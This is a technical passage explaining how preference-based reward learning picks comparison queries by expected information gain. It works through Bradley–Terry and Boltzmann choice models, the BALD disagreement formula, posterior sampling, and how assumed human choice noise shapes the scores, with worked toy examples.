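# Mutual information and entropy criteria for choosing preference comparisons

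## What makes the answer to a preference question informative?

Preference-based reward learning finds out what a person wants by showing them two or more options and asking which is better. From the choices, a computer system infers a reward function, a rule that scores every option, with higher scores for those the person likes more. Robotics researchers use the method to teach robots how to move, and language model developers use it to steer chatbots towards responses people prefer. Each answer takes someone's time, so the choice of questions matters. One family of selection rules scores each possible question by how many bits of information its answer should provide on average.

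*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) uses the example of a household robot that picks up plates from a kitchen table. Users differ in how far they want the robot to stay from obstacles and how fast they want it to move, so the robot shows its user two trajectories (complete runs of the motion) and the user picks one. The set of options shown is a preference query, $Q$, and the user's pick is the answer, $y$.

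The system describes each option $\xi$ by a list of measurable features $\Phi(\xi)$, such as average speed or smallest distance to an obstacle. In the simplest and most common model the reward is a weighted sum of those features:

$$R_w(\xi) = w \cdot \Phi(\xi) = w_1\Phi_1(\xi) + w_2\Phi_2(\xi) + \dots$$

The weights $w$ are the reward parameters. Someone in a hurry has a large weight on speed, and someone with heirloom china has a large weight on clearance. The features can be measured, so learning the reward means learning $w$. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) applies the same formula to language models, writing the reward of a response as a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal representation of the prompt and response together. LLaMA 7B, a fairly small model, uses 4,096 such numbers.

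Comparisons are useful because people often can't demonstrate what they want. Bıyık (2022) points out in a doctoral thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, that a robot arm with many joints is hard to steer by hand, and cites research suggesting that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. For text, Liu and colleagues note that it is much easier to say which of two responses is better than to write an ideal one. But each comparison conveys little, because it yields a single choice between two whole runs, while a demonstration attaches an action to every moment of a task.

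### From rewards to choices

People do not always pick the option with the higher reward, because they misjudge, get distracted, or barely care which they get. A system that learns from their answers therefore needs a model of how likely each answer is for a person with given weights.

The standard model comes from taste testing. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, recalls that he came to the subject through sensory testing, where tasters tire quickly and judge best when they have only a few samples in front of them. The model that he and Milton Terry proposed in 1952 gives each item $i$ a positive "worth" $\pi_i$ and sets the probability of choosing $i$ over $j$ at $\pi_i/(\pi_i+\pi_j)$. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo seems to have got there first, in 1929, for chess players. If reward is the logarithm of worth, the Bradley–Terry model becomes

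$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}.$$

The log-odds of preferring $A$ equal the reward of $A$ minus the reward of $B$, so adding ten to every reward would not change any prediction.

One of Bradley's examples illustrates how well such a simple rule can work. In a taste test of four variants of one product, with 372 comparisons in total, the second variant beat the first in 112 of 140 comparisons. The fitted worths were 0.52 for the second variant and 0.11 for the first, which predict about 116 wins. Bradley's test of fit across the whole table gave no reason to doubt the model, and he reports that the model usually fits food and consumer data well. When it fails, he says, the cause is often an item with a characteristic that the others lack.

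For queries with any number of options, and for people of varying reliability, reward learning uses the Boltzmann choice model:

$$P(y=\xi_k \mid Q, w) = \frac{e^{\beta R_w(\xi_k)}}{\sum_{\xi \in Q} e^{\beta R_w(\xi)}}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the rationality coefficient. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. With two options and $\beta = 1$, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. If the two rewards are equal, the person chooses each option with probability 0.50. If they differ by 1, the person chooses the better option with probability 0.73, and if they differ by 3, with probability 0.95.

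Choosing questions for a robot differs from choosing them for taste testers because the robot's rewards come from shared features. In the original model, each item has its own worth, so earlier answers about other items give no information about a new one. With shared features, an answer about two trajectories gives information about the weights $w$, and therefore about every other trajectory the robot could produce.

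### What one answer does to the system's beliefs

Before asking anything, the system holds a prior, a probability distribution over $w$ that says how plausible each set of weights is. After an answer it applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(w \mid Q, y) \propto P(y \mid Q, w)\,P(w).$$

The choice model supplies the first factor. Multiplying by it shifts probability toward the weights that made the observed answer more likely, and rescaling brings the total back to one. The result is the posterior, which serves as the prior for the next question. This update assumes that each answer depends only on the current query and $w$, not on fatigue or earlier questions.

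Suppose the robot has only two hypotheses, that its user likes speed or that its user dislikes it, and gives each a probability of 0.50. It shows the user a fast run and a slow run. A user who likes speed rates the fast run 1 unit higher than the slow run, and a user who dislikes speed rates it 1 unit lower. With $\beta = 1$, the first user picks the fast run with probability 0.73 and the second with probability 0.27. If the user picks the fast run, the probability that this user likes speed rises from 0.50 to 0.73.

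### Measuring the progress in bits

Entropy puts a number on uncertainty. For a quantity with possible values of probability $p_1, p_2, \dots$ it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

in bits. When there are only two possibilities, with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, this becomes the binary entropy function,

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of $h(0.5) = 1$ bit. A coin that lands heads 75% of the time is still quite unpredictable, with $h(0.75) = 0.81$ bits, while one that lands heads 95% of the time has only $h(0.95) = 0.29$ bits. A coin that always lands on the same side has zero entropy.

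The robot in the toy case began with 1 bit of uncertainty about its user. After the answer it had $h(0.73) = 0.84$. The answer therefore carried 0.16 bits of information, and by symmetry the opposite answer would have carried the same amount. In general the two answers differ, and the system must weigh the drop in entropy after each possible answer by the probability of getting it. That average is the expected information gain:

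$$I(w; y \mid Q) = H(w) - \mathbb{E}_y\left[H(w \mid y, Q)\right].$$

This quantity is also called the mutual information between $w$ and $y$. It is never negative, and it is zero when $w$ and $y$ are independent. A surprising answer can leave the system less sure about $w$, but averaged over all possible answers, its uncertainty does not increase.

The toy robot could also have chosen a different pair of runs. The table compares four pairs, each with even prior odds on the two hypotheses and $\beta = 1$.

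| Reward gap (fast minus slow) if the user likes speed | Gap if the user dislikes speed | Belief in "likes speed" after the user picks the fast run | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 0.73 | 0.16 bits |
| +3 | −3 | 0.95 | about 0.7 bits |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| +3 | +3 | 0.50 | 0 |

The robot learns little or nothing from the two pairs in the bottom rows. When both gaps are zero, either kind of user would choose at random, so the answer gives no information about which kind of user is answering. When both gaps are +3, perhaps because the slow run also drops a plate, either kind of user would almost always pick the fast run, so the robot could have predicted the answer. An answer is informative only when the hypotheses predict different choices and the person chooses reliably enough for the difference to show.

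The robot could not have gained more than 1 bit from one answer, whichever pair of runs was compared. Mutual information is symmetric, so the information the answer gives about $w$ equals the information $w$ gives about the answer. This can't exceed the entropy of the answer, which is at most 1 bit when the answer has two possible values. Ten answers therefore give at most 10 bits, just enough to identify one of 1,024 equally plausible candidates if the person never errs and every question splits the remaining candidates exactly in half. Real answers give less. A budget of a few hundred answers is small for a reward model with 4,096 weights.

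Drawing pairs at random uses that budget poorly, and increasingly so as learning goes on. Suppose the toy robot has become 90 per cent sure that its user likes speed. The question in the table's first row now yields 0.06 bits, down from 0.16 at the outset, because the robot already knows most of the answer. The question's wording and the user's reliability have not changed. How informative a question is depends on the robot's current beliefs, so a list of good questions drawn up in advance becomes less useful as the robot learns.

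### From experiments to preferences

The idea of choosing observations by their expected information is older than machine learning. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, applied a measure from Claude Shannon's theory of communication to scientific experiments. The measure depends on the experimenter's prior over the unknown parameters. Lindley used it to solve experimental design problems where the aim is to learn about the world rather than to reach a decision. In Lindley's terms, the pair shown in a preference query is the experiment, the answer is its outcome, and $w$ is the unknown.

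Researchers still disagree about Lindley's separation of knowledge from decisions. The rival approach chooses data to minimise the expected losses from later decisions. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) concede that performance is the ultimate objective for most learners, but object that the expected loss is often very hard to compute and that a designer may not know in advance which losses will matter. Information gain avoids both difficulties because it does not depend on how the knowledge will be used. For the same reason, it counts a bit about a weight that never affects the robot's behaviour the same as a bit about one that does.

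MacKay (1992), in *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*, brought the approach to machine learning, where a model can choose the data it learns from. He derived three criteria, each based on a different answer to what one wants information about. He also warned that all three assume the hypothesis space is correct, and that this "may prove to be their main weakness". In preference learning, the hypothesis space includes the list of features and the choice model. If users care about noise and no feature measures it, the system can become very confident about the wrong weights while the information score still shows steady progress.

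Houlsby and colleagues extended the approach to preferences by treating a pair of items as a single input and the preference as its binary label, which turned preference learning into a classification problem. Their method, Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD), computes the score from uncertainty about answers instead of uncertainty about parameters. Eight years later, Bıyık and colleagues used expected information gain to choose the trajectories that a robot shows its user.

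### One question at a time

Ideally, the system would plan the whole interview, choosing the questions that together reveal the most about $w$, with each later question depending on the answers so far. But the size of such a plan grows exponentially with the number of questions. A plan for ten two-option questions has to specify 1,023 questions, one for each possible sequence of answers so far. Finding the best plan is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

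Practical systems look only one step ahead. They compute the expected information gain of every candidate query under the current posterior, ask the query with the highest score, update the posterior with the answer, and repeat. Computer scientists call this procedure greedy because it picks the best next query without accounting for later ones. Bıyık and colleagues also subtract a penalty for the user's time and effort from each score, and stop when every remaining query scores below zero.

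Bıyık and colleagues first offered a theoretical guarantee for choosing questions greedily, without planning ahead. Information gain is submodular, a form of diminishing returns in which a question adds less, on average, the more questions have come before it. From this they argued that a greedy sequence about three times as long as the best possible one would collect at least 95 per cent as much information. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), which develops the same method further, drops the guarantee. When each question depends on earlier answers, the guarantee requires diminishing returns after every possible run of answers, not just on average, and information gain does not meet that requirement.

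The toy robot shows how that can happen. When it was 90 per cent confident that its user likes speed, its question was worth 0.06 bits. If the user then picks the slow run, the robot's confidence drops to 77 per cent, and the value of the same question, asked about a fresh pair of similar runs, doubles to 0.12 bits. Greedy selection adjusts by rescoring every question after each answer, but it does not account for such a reversal in advance. The reasons to use it are that each step takes little compute and that it performs well in experiments.

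## How can the information be computed before the answer is known?

Greedy selection requires a score for every candidate query before the user answers. Expected information gain provides one by averaging the drop in entropy over the possible answers. Calculating it directly from this definition takes a few lines of arithmetic when there are two hypotheses about the user, but is usually impractical with a realistic reward model, so working systems compute the same quantity in a different way.

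### Why the definition is hard to use directly

One difficulty is computing the entropy of $w$, which requires knowing how probability is spread over the whole space of weights. A grid with ten values per weight has 10,000 points for four weights and $10^{20}$ for twenty. Houlsby and colleagues add that estimates of entropy from samples are prone to bias. They also work with Gaussian processes, flexible models with infinitely many parameters, for which the entropy of the parameters is not well defined. Earlier researchers, including MacKay, calculated the entropy of a simpler approximation to the posterior.

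The other difficulty is the number of updates, since each candidate query needs one hypothetical posterior for every possible answer. Bıyık and colleagues chose each question in their simulations from a pool of 500,000 trajectory pairs, so the direct method would need a million posterior updates per question. At a hundredth of a second per update, the user would wait almost three hours for the next question.

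### From uncertainty about weights to uncertainty about answers

The way out is the symmetry of mutual information, which takes three steps to prove.

An entropy is an average of negative logarithms. The present entropy of $w$ is the average of $-\log_2 P(w)$, and the expected entropy after the answer is the average of $-\log_2 P(w \mid y, Q)$. Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$I(w;y \mid Q) = \mathbb{E}_{w,y}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(w \mid y,Q)}{P(w)}\right].$$

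The average is over pairs of weights and answers, with $w$ drawn from the system's present beliefs and $y$ from the choice model for a person with those weights. $Q$ does not appear in the denominator because the system learns nothing about the user just by picking a question.

Next comes Bayes' rule, this time with its scaling constant written out:

$$P(w \mid y,Q) = \frac{P(y \mid Q,w)\,P(w)}{P(y \mid Q)}, \qquad P(y \mid Q) = \mathbb{E}_w\left[P(y \mid Q,w)\right].$$

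The constant $P(y \mid Q)$ is the pooled prediction, the probability of the answer after averaging over everything the system believes about $w$. Dividing both sides by $P(w)$ gives

$$\frac{P(w \mid y,Q)}{P(w)} = \frac{P(y \mid Q,w)}{P(y \mid Q)}.$$

If an answer would make some set of weights twice as probable, then knowing those weights would make the answer twice as probable.

Finally, the right-hand ratio replaces the left-hand one inside the average, and the logarithm splits in two:

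$$I(w;y \mid Q) = \mathbb{E}_{w,y}\left[\log_2 P(y \mid Q,w) - \log_2 P(y \mid Q)\right] = \underbrace{H(y \mid Q)}_{\text{answer entropy}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\left[H(y \mid Q,w)\right]}_{\text{expected choice noise}}.$$

Answer entropy is the system's total uncertainty about what the user will pick. Expected choice noise is the average uncertainty that would remain if the system knew $w$ exactly. The difference is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing $w$, and it equals the amount the system can expect to learn about $w$ from the answer.

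We can check the new formula on the toy robot that was 90 per cent sure its user likes speed. The definition gives a gain of 0.06 bits, because the robot's entropy about the user falls from 0.47 bits to an average of 0.41. The new formula doesn't require working out what the robot would believe after each answer. It uses the probability that the user picks the fast run, $0.9 \times 0.73 + 0.1 \times 0.27 = 0.68$, which gives an answer entropy of 0.90 bits. If the robot knew which kind of user it had, the answer would still have 0.84 bits of entropy, so the gain is again $0.90 - 0.84 = 0.06$ bits.

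That removes both difficulties. A two-option question has only two possible answers, however many weights the reward model has, so every entropy in the formula is the entropy of a binary variable. The system also needs only its current posterior to evaluate all 500,000 candidates, and it updates that posterior once, after the user answers.

Houlsby and colleagues found a further advantage of BALD when they compared it with the Informative Vector Machine, which scores data by the approximate entropy of the parameters. The Informative Vector Machine has to approximate the posterior again after each hypothetical update, and errors in the new approximation can look like information. On a synthetic dataset with a cluster of noisy points, it kept selecting points of one class from the cluster, which lowered the calculated entropy quickly but, in their word, "artificially".

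### Four queries compared

Suppose a system has two equally likely reward hypotheses and four candidate queries. The table gives the probability, under each hypothesis, that the user picks the first option. The last three columns are in bits.

| Query | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Pooled prediction | Answer entropy | Expected choice noise | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
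| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| D | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

The system is equally unsure how the user will answer A and B, so answer entropy alone would score both at 1 bit. For A, the uncertainty is all choice noise, because both hypotheses predict that the user is equally likely to pick either option. For B, the user will almost certainly know which option to pick, and the system is unsure only because it does not know which kind of user it has. Bıyık and colleagues use a similar pair of queries to explain why maximising information gain leads a robot to ask questions that people find easy.

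Query C has a high answer entropy, 0.81 bits, but nearly all of it is noise. Both hypotheses favour the first option, so if the user picks it, belief in hypothesis 1 rises only from 0.50 to 0.60, a gain of 0.03 bits. The second option has a probability of only 0.25, but if the user picks it, belief in hypothesis 2 rises from 0.50 to 0.80, a gain of 0.28 bits. The average gain, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 0.09 bits. It would take at least eight answers to queries like C to provide as much information, on average, as one answer to B.

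If the user picked the second option in D, the system would gain 0.35 bits, more than from any answer to C. But the system assigns that answer a probability of only 3%, so D provides very little information on average.

### Information gain as disagreement

The proof contains a third way to write the score. For a fixed $w$, averaging the logarithm of $P(y \mid Q,w)/P(y \mid Q)$ over the answers gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in bits of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two are identical. Therefore

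$$I(w;y \mid Q) = \mathbb{E}_w\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(y \mid Q,w)\,\big\|\,P(y \mid Q)\big)\right].$$

Each possible $w$ gives a prediction of the answer, and the score is the average divergence of these predictions from their mean. This is the "disagreement" in the name BALD. Information theorists call this quantity the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which *Nonextensive Generalizations of the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008) also writes both as a difference of entropies and as an average divergence from the mean.

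For query C, the pooled prediction is 0.75. Hypothesis 1, which predicts 0.90, diverges from it by 0.105 bits, and hypothesis 2, which predicts 0.60, diverges by 0.078. The average is 0.09 bits, as in the table. For query A both divergences are zero.

An older method, query by committee, draws several models from the posterior, has each vote for the answer it predicts is more likely, and selects the question with the most evenly split vote. Both hypotheses would vote for the first option on query C, so a vote count would show no disagreement. As Houlsby and colleagues point out, counting votes ignores how confident each prediction is. BALD accounts for the difference in confidence, so it gives C a small positive score.

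### Averaging over samples

Real systems have more than two hypotheses, and usually a continuous range of them. They replace the posterior by a finite set of samples $w_1, \dots, w_M$, each a complete set of reward parameters that is plausible given the answers so far. Write $p_m(y) = P(y \mid Q,w_m)$ for the prediction of sample $m$, and $\bar p(y)$ for the average of the $M$ predictions. The score is then approximately

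$$\hat I(Q) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{y} p_m(y)\,\log_2\frac{p_m(y)}{\bar p(y)}.$$

Bıyık and colleagues use this formula for queries with any number of options. For two options, with $p_m$ now standing for the probability of the first, it reduces to

$$\hat I(Q) = h(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} h(p_m),$$

the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions. The order of the operations matters. If all the samples predict 0.50, the two terms cancel. If half of them predict 0.95 and half 0.05, the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0.29.

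The system draws its samples once per question. For each candidate, it calculates the reward gap between the two options under every sample, turns the gaps into choice probabilities with the Bradley–Terry formula, and applies the formula above. With 100 samples and 500,000 candidates, it computes 50 million choice probabilities. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, each probability requires only a short dot product and one evaluation of the logistic function, and the system can score all the candidates in parallel.

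With few samples, the score is too low on average because the system applies a curved function to an estimated pooled prediction. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) identifies this source of bias in similar estimators. A poor approximation to the posterior also distorts the score, however many samples the system draws. But an error does little harm to the choice if it leaves the candidates' relative values intact, as *Simulation-based optimal Bayesian experimental design for nonlinear systems* (2011) notes of estimator bias.

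Preference queries are an easy case because the system can list every possible answer. When the outcome of an experiment is a continuous measurement, the usual method simulates many outcomes and then runs another simulation for each one to estimate its overall probability. Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2017) showed in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* that this nested method needs about a thousand times as many samples to cut the mean squared error a hundredfold. A direct sum over a short list of answers needs only a hundred times as many for the same reduction.

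Their test case was a preference question from psychology experiments on patience: "Would you prefer £A now, or £B in D days?" They fixed the delayed offer at £100 in 50 days and scored every immediate offer from £1 to £100. When both methods used 10,000 samples, the nested scores varied far more from run to run than the scores from the direct sum. With such noisy scores, a system that picks the highest one may choose a query whose score is high only by chance.

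### Where the samples come from

For rewards with a handful of weights, Bıyık and colleagues drew 100 samples with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which moves through the space of weights by proposing random steps. The simplest version always accepts a step to more probable weights and sometimes accepts a step to less probable ones, so that it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The algorithm only compares the probabilities of two points, so it doesn't need to calculate the scaling constant in Bayes' rule.

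Houlsby and colleagues instead approximate the posterior by a Gaussian, which also yields a closed formula for the score. They tested each approximation on a standard cancer dataset, a classification task, by comparing the information in the query it selected with the information in the best query available. The closed formula, applied to an accurately sampled posterior, lost only 0.16 per cent. The Gaussian approximations lost much more. Expectation propagation, which refines the Gaussian one observation at a time, lost about 7.5 per cent, and Laplace's method, which centres the Gaussian on the posterior's peak and matches the curvature there, lost about 42 per cent. Nearly all the loss on this dataset therefore came from approximating the posterior rather than the entropy.

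Neural networks have too many parameters for either approach in its plain form. The common substitute is an ensemble, which trains several networks on the same answers from different random starting points and treats each network as one sample. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, used seven networks. They also tried dropout, which runs a single network many times with different units randomly switched off, and used 30 of these runs as samples. The number of networks made little difference when they selected queries by information gain for a simulated hopping robot. The robot's final score was 1,089 with three networks, 1,092 with seven and 1,129 with fourteen, but each figure is based on only three runs.

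In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) keep a Gaussian posterior but confine it to 200 directions in the network's parameter space. A Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements, updates the Gaussian after each answer without retraining on the earlier ones. The system can then draw any number of sample networks from the Gaussian. Learning from 60 actively chosen queries took about 12 minutes, compared with nearly six hours with a Laplace approximation and 13 hours with a sampler applied to the network's last layer.

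They also varied the number of samples. With the filter, the final log-likelihood of held-out answers (closer to zero is better) was −0.22 with five samples and −0.26 with 100. An ensemble improved from −0.52 with five networks to −0.31 with 100, still worse than the filter with five samples. These figures also come from three runs each, and the samples that scored the queries also made the final predictions, so the test does not isolate the effect on query selection. Still, like the cancer result, it suggests that a better posterior can help more than extra samples from a worse one.

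## How does noise in human choices enter the score?

Expected information gain is answer entropy minus expected choice noise, and the assumed choice model shapes both terms. For two options $A$ and $B$, let $g_w = R_w(A) - R_w(B)$ be the reward gap for a person with weights $w$, and let $S(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ be the logistic function. Under the Boltzmann model this person picks $A$ with probability $S(\beta g_w)$, so

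$$I(w;y \mid Q) = h\big(\mathbb{E}_w[S(\beta g_w)]\big) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[h(S(\beta g_w))\big].$$

Noise in a person's choices raises the second term. It also changes the first term, because it pulls every prediction towards 0.50 before the system averages them. Changing $\beta$ can therefore change which query scores highest, as well as the scores themselves.

### From random answers to error-free ones

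As $\beta$ approaches 0, $S(\beta g_w)$ approaches 0.50 for every $w$ and every pair. Both terms approach 1 bit, so the score of every query approaches zero.

As $\beta$ grows without bound, the person always picks the option with the higher reward. Anyone who knew $w$ could predict the answer with certainty, so the second term vanishes. The score becomes the entropy of a noiseless answer,

$$I(w;y \mid Q) \to h\big(P(g_w > 0)\big),$$

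where $P(g_w>0)$ is the posterior probability that $A$ has the higher reward. Any pair that splits the posterior in half now scores a full bit.

If the person answers without error, the score doesn't depend on how similar the two options are. With a linear reward, the gap in reward between them is $w \cdot \Delta$, where $\Delta = \Phi(A) - \Phi(B)$ is the difference between their features. The gap is zero for weights on the plane through the origin perpendicular to $\Delta$, and the answer reveals which side of that plane $w$ lies on. Scaling $\Delta$ down doesn't move the plane, so two runs that differ only in clearance score the same whether the difference is a millimetre or a metre. The exception is a pair with exactly equal features, which scores zero because there is no plane.

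The table gives scores in bits for three pairs at different values of $\beta$. For each pair, the system has two equally likely hypotheses, and the column heading gives the reward gap under each.

| $\beta$ | Gaps +3 and −3 | Gaps +0.1 and −0.1 | Gaps +10 and +4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.00002 | 0.014 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.002 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

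At $\beta = 1$, the first pair scores about 400 times as high as the second. At $\beta = 100$, with the same rewards, the two pairs score the same. The first pair's advantage comes entirely from the assumption that people make more mistakes when two options are close.

The third pair shows how $\beta$ affects the ranking. Both hypotheses favour the same option, so an error-free answer would not help distinguish them. But a very noisy person picks that option more often if the gap is 10 than if it is 4, so their answer gives some information about the gap. At $\beta = 0.1$ the third pair scores nearly as much as the first and far more than the second. The best query for a very noisy person is therefore the one whose reward gap is most uncertain in size, whereas only the sign of the gap matters for an error-free person.

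Noise can be independent of the gap. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a model, introduced by Christiano and colleagues in 2017, in which the person follows the Boltzmann rule 90 per cent of the time and otherwise answers at random. If $\beta$ is very large, such a person errs on 5 per cent of queries, whatever the gap, so every pair that splits the posterior in half scores $1 - h(0.05) = 0.71$ bits. Information gain favours distinguishable options only when errors in the model become rarer as the gap widens.

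### Reliability and the length of w

With a linear reward, the choice probabilities contain $\beta$ and $w$ only as a product, so doubling every weight and halving $\beta$ leaves every prediction unchanged. For example, a reward gap of 2 with $\beta = 1$ and a gap of 4 with $\beta = 0.5$ both give a probability of 0.88 of choosing the higher-reward option. No number of answers can therefore show whether a person has strong preferences and chooses carelessly or has mild preferences and chooses carefully. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, concludes that any claim about the right amount of noise is "vacuous without fixing the reward scale".

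One of the two therefore has to be fixed by convention. How consistently the person chooses is then measured by the length of $w$ if $\beta$ is set to 1, or by $\beta$ if the length of $w$ is set to 1. The convention does not affect the information gain, provided the prior is converted along with the weights, because relabelling an unknown does not change how much an answer reveals about it. Raising $\beta$ while keeping the same prior on $w$ does change the scores, because it means assuming that the person is more reliable.

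The *Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that measuring $\beta$ separately requires a calibration reward function, a set of rewards already known when the person answers the questions. The person's error rate on those questions then gives $\beta$.

The ambiguity becomes much worse if $\beta$ can differ from one pair to the next, for example because people attend more closely to some comparisons than to others. Suppose people prefer $A$ to $B$ 73 per cent of the time, $B$ to $C$ 73 per cent, and $A$ to $C$ 88 per cent. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 fit these figures with $\beta = 1$ throughout. Rewards of 10, 1 and 0 fit them equally well if $\beta$ is 1/9 for the first pair, 1 for the second and 1/5 for the third. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that, in general, any rewards that agree with the majority choice on every pair can fit the data exactly. Collecting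 more answers of the same kind or using a larger reward model does not help to identify the right rewards. A system that scores queries by information about $w$ therefore has to restrict how $\beta$ varies, and most systems assume that it is constant.

### Gaussian noise and a kernel for pairs

The logistic curve is an assumption. Pitis derives the Boltzmann form from axioms. The central axiom is that the relative odds of two options should not depend on what else is available, which restricts the model only when there are at least three options. With two, any increasing function of the reward gap satisfies the axiom, so researchers can pick a curve that makes the calculations easy.

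Houlsby and colleagues chose the probit model, which replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable, $\Phi$. (This $\Phi$ takes a single number and has nothing to do with the feature list $\Phi(\xi)$.) In their model a function $f$ gives each item its reward. Each time the person judges an item, Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ disturbs that reward, and the person picks whichever item comes out higher. The difference between two independent disturbances has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}s$, so

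$$P(u \text{ preferred to } v \mid f) = \Phi\left(\frac{f(u)-f(v)}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right).$$

The scale is ambiguous here too, since doubling both $f$ and $s$ leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Houlsby and colleagues remove this ambiguity by choosing units in which $\sqrt{2}s = 1$.

They don't assume that $f$ is a weighted sum of features. They give it a Gaussian process prior, under which the rewards of any finite set of items have a joint Gaussian distribution. A kernel $k(u,v)$ supplies the covariances, and it is usually large for similar items, so that similar items tend to have similar rewards. The answer depends on $f$ only through the gap $g(u,v) = f(u)-f(v)$. A difference of Gaussian variables is Gaussian, so $g$ also has a Gaussian process prior. Expanding the covariance of two such gaps gives its kernel:

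$$k_{\text{pref}}\big((u,v),(u',v')\big) = k(u,u') + k(v,v') - k(u,v') - k(v,u').$$

This preference kernel lets Houlsby and colleagues treat preference learning as classification. Swapping the items in a pair reverses the sign of the gap, so the predicted probabilities of the two answers add up to 1. The kernel also determines how much uncertainty there is about a pair before any data is collected. Suppose each item's reward has a variance of 1. If the covariance of the two rewards is 0.9, the gap has a variance of $1 + 1 - 1.8 = 0.2$, and if the covariance is 0.1, the gap has a variance of 1.8. The gap between similar items starts out much less uncertain because their rewards are likely to be close.

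After some answers, the approximate posterior for the gap is Gaussian, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The score depends only on these two numbers, however complicated $f$ is. They correspond to the mean and spread of the log-odds in the Bradley–Terry model, but are in probit units. Near a tie, one probit unit equals about 1.6 units of log-odds.

The answer entropy has an exact formula. The person picks $u$ when the gap plus the noise is positive, and that sum is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2 + 1$. The pooled prediction is therefore $\Phi(\mu/\sqrt{\sigma^2+1})$. The expected choice noise has no such formula, but Houlsby and colleagues noticed that the curve $h(\Phi(x))$ is very close to a bell curve, $\exp(-x^2/(\pi \ln 2))$. Averaging a bell curve over a Gaussian is a standard integral, and the score in bits becomes

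$$I \approx h\left(\Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)\right) - \frac{C}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+C^2}}\exp\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2(\sigma^2+C^2)}\right), \qquad C = \sqrt{\frac{\pi \ln 2}{2}} \approx 1.04.$$

For $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 1$, the answer entropy is 0.79 bits and the expected choice noise is 0.57 bits, so the gain is 0.23 bits.

Houlsby and colleagues put the largest error from the bell curve at 0.27 per cent, which occurs when $\mu = \pm 2.05$ and $\sigma$ is close to zero. This is a percentage of one bit, so the absolute error stays below 0.003 bits. That is negligible for a query worth 0.23 bits, but late in learning the best remaining queries may be worth only a few thousandths of a bit, and the error can be as large as the differences between them. At $\mu = 2.05$ and $\sigma = 0$, where the true gain is zero, the formula gives −0.0027 bits.

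The role of noise is easier to see in a version by Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, which keeps $s$ as an explicit quantity. With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ now in reward units, the score is

$$I \approx h\left(\Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+2s^2}}\right)\right) - \sqrt{\frac{\pi \ln 2\, s^2}{\pi \ln 2\, s^2+2\sigma^2}}\,\exp\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{\pi \ln 2\, s^2+2\sigma^2}\right).$$

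As $s$ grows, both terms approach 1 and the score approaches zero. As $s$ shrinks to zero, the second term goes to zero and the first becomes the entropy of a noiseless answer. These are the same two limits found above for $\beta$. If the two options are identical, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are both zero, each term equals 1, and the score is zero for any positive $s$. Bıyık and colleagues use this to prove that the system never gains by asking someone to compare a trajectory with itself. They also fix $f$ at zero for one arbitrary reference point, because adding a constant to every reward does not change any choices.

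The Bradley–Terry model has no equally convenient formula, but its integrals are easy to compute numerically. *Hybrid-MST* (Li, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2018) uses this model to choose comparisons for tasks such as rating image and video quality. It approximates the posterior over the items' scores by a Gaussian with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, so the gap between items $i$ and $j$ has variance $\Sigma_{ii} + \Sigma_{jj} - 2\Sigma_{ij}$. It then computes each average from 30 points using Gauss–Hermite quadrature. The paper presents the information about the gap as a local alternative to the information about all the scores. With exact calculations the two would be equal, because the answer depends on the scores only through the gap.

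### When little uncertainty remains

A much simpler formula applies once the system has narrowed down the log-odds for a pair. Let the log-odds have posterior mean $\mu$ and small spread $\sigma$, and let $p = S(\mu)$ be the predicted probability that the person picks the first option. The derivation uses natural logarithms, so the result is in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

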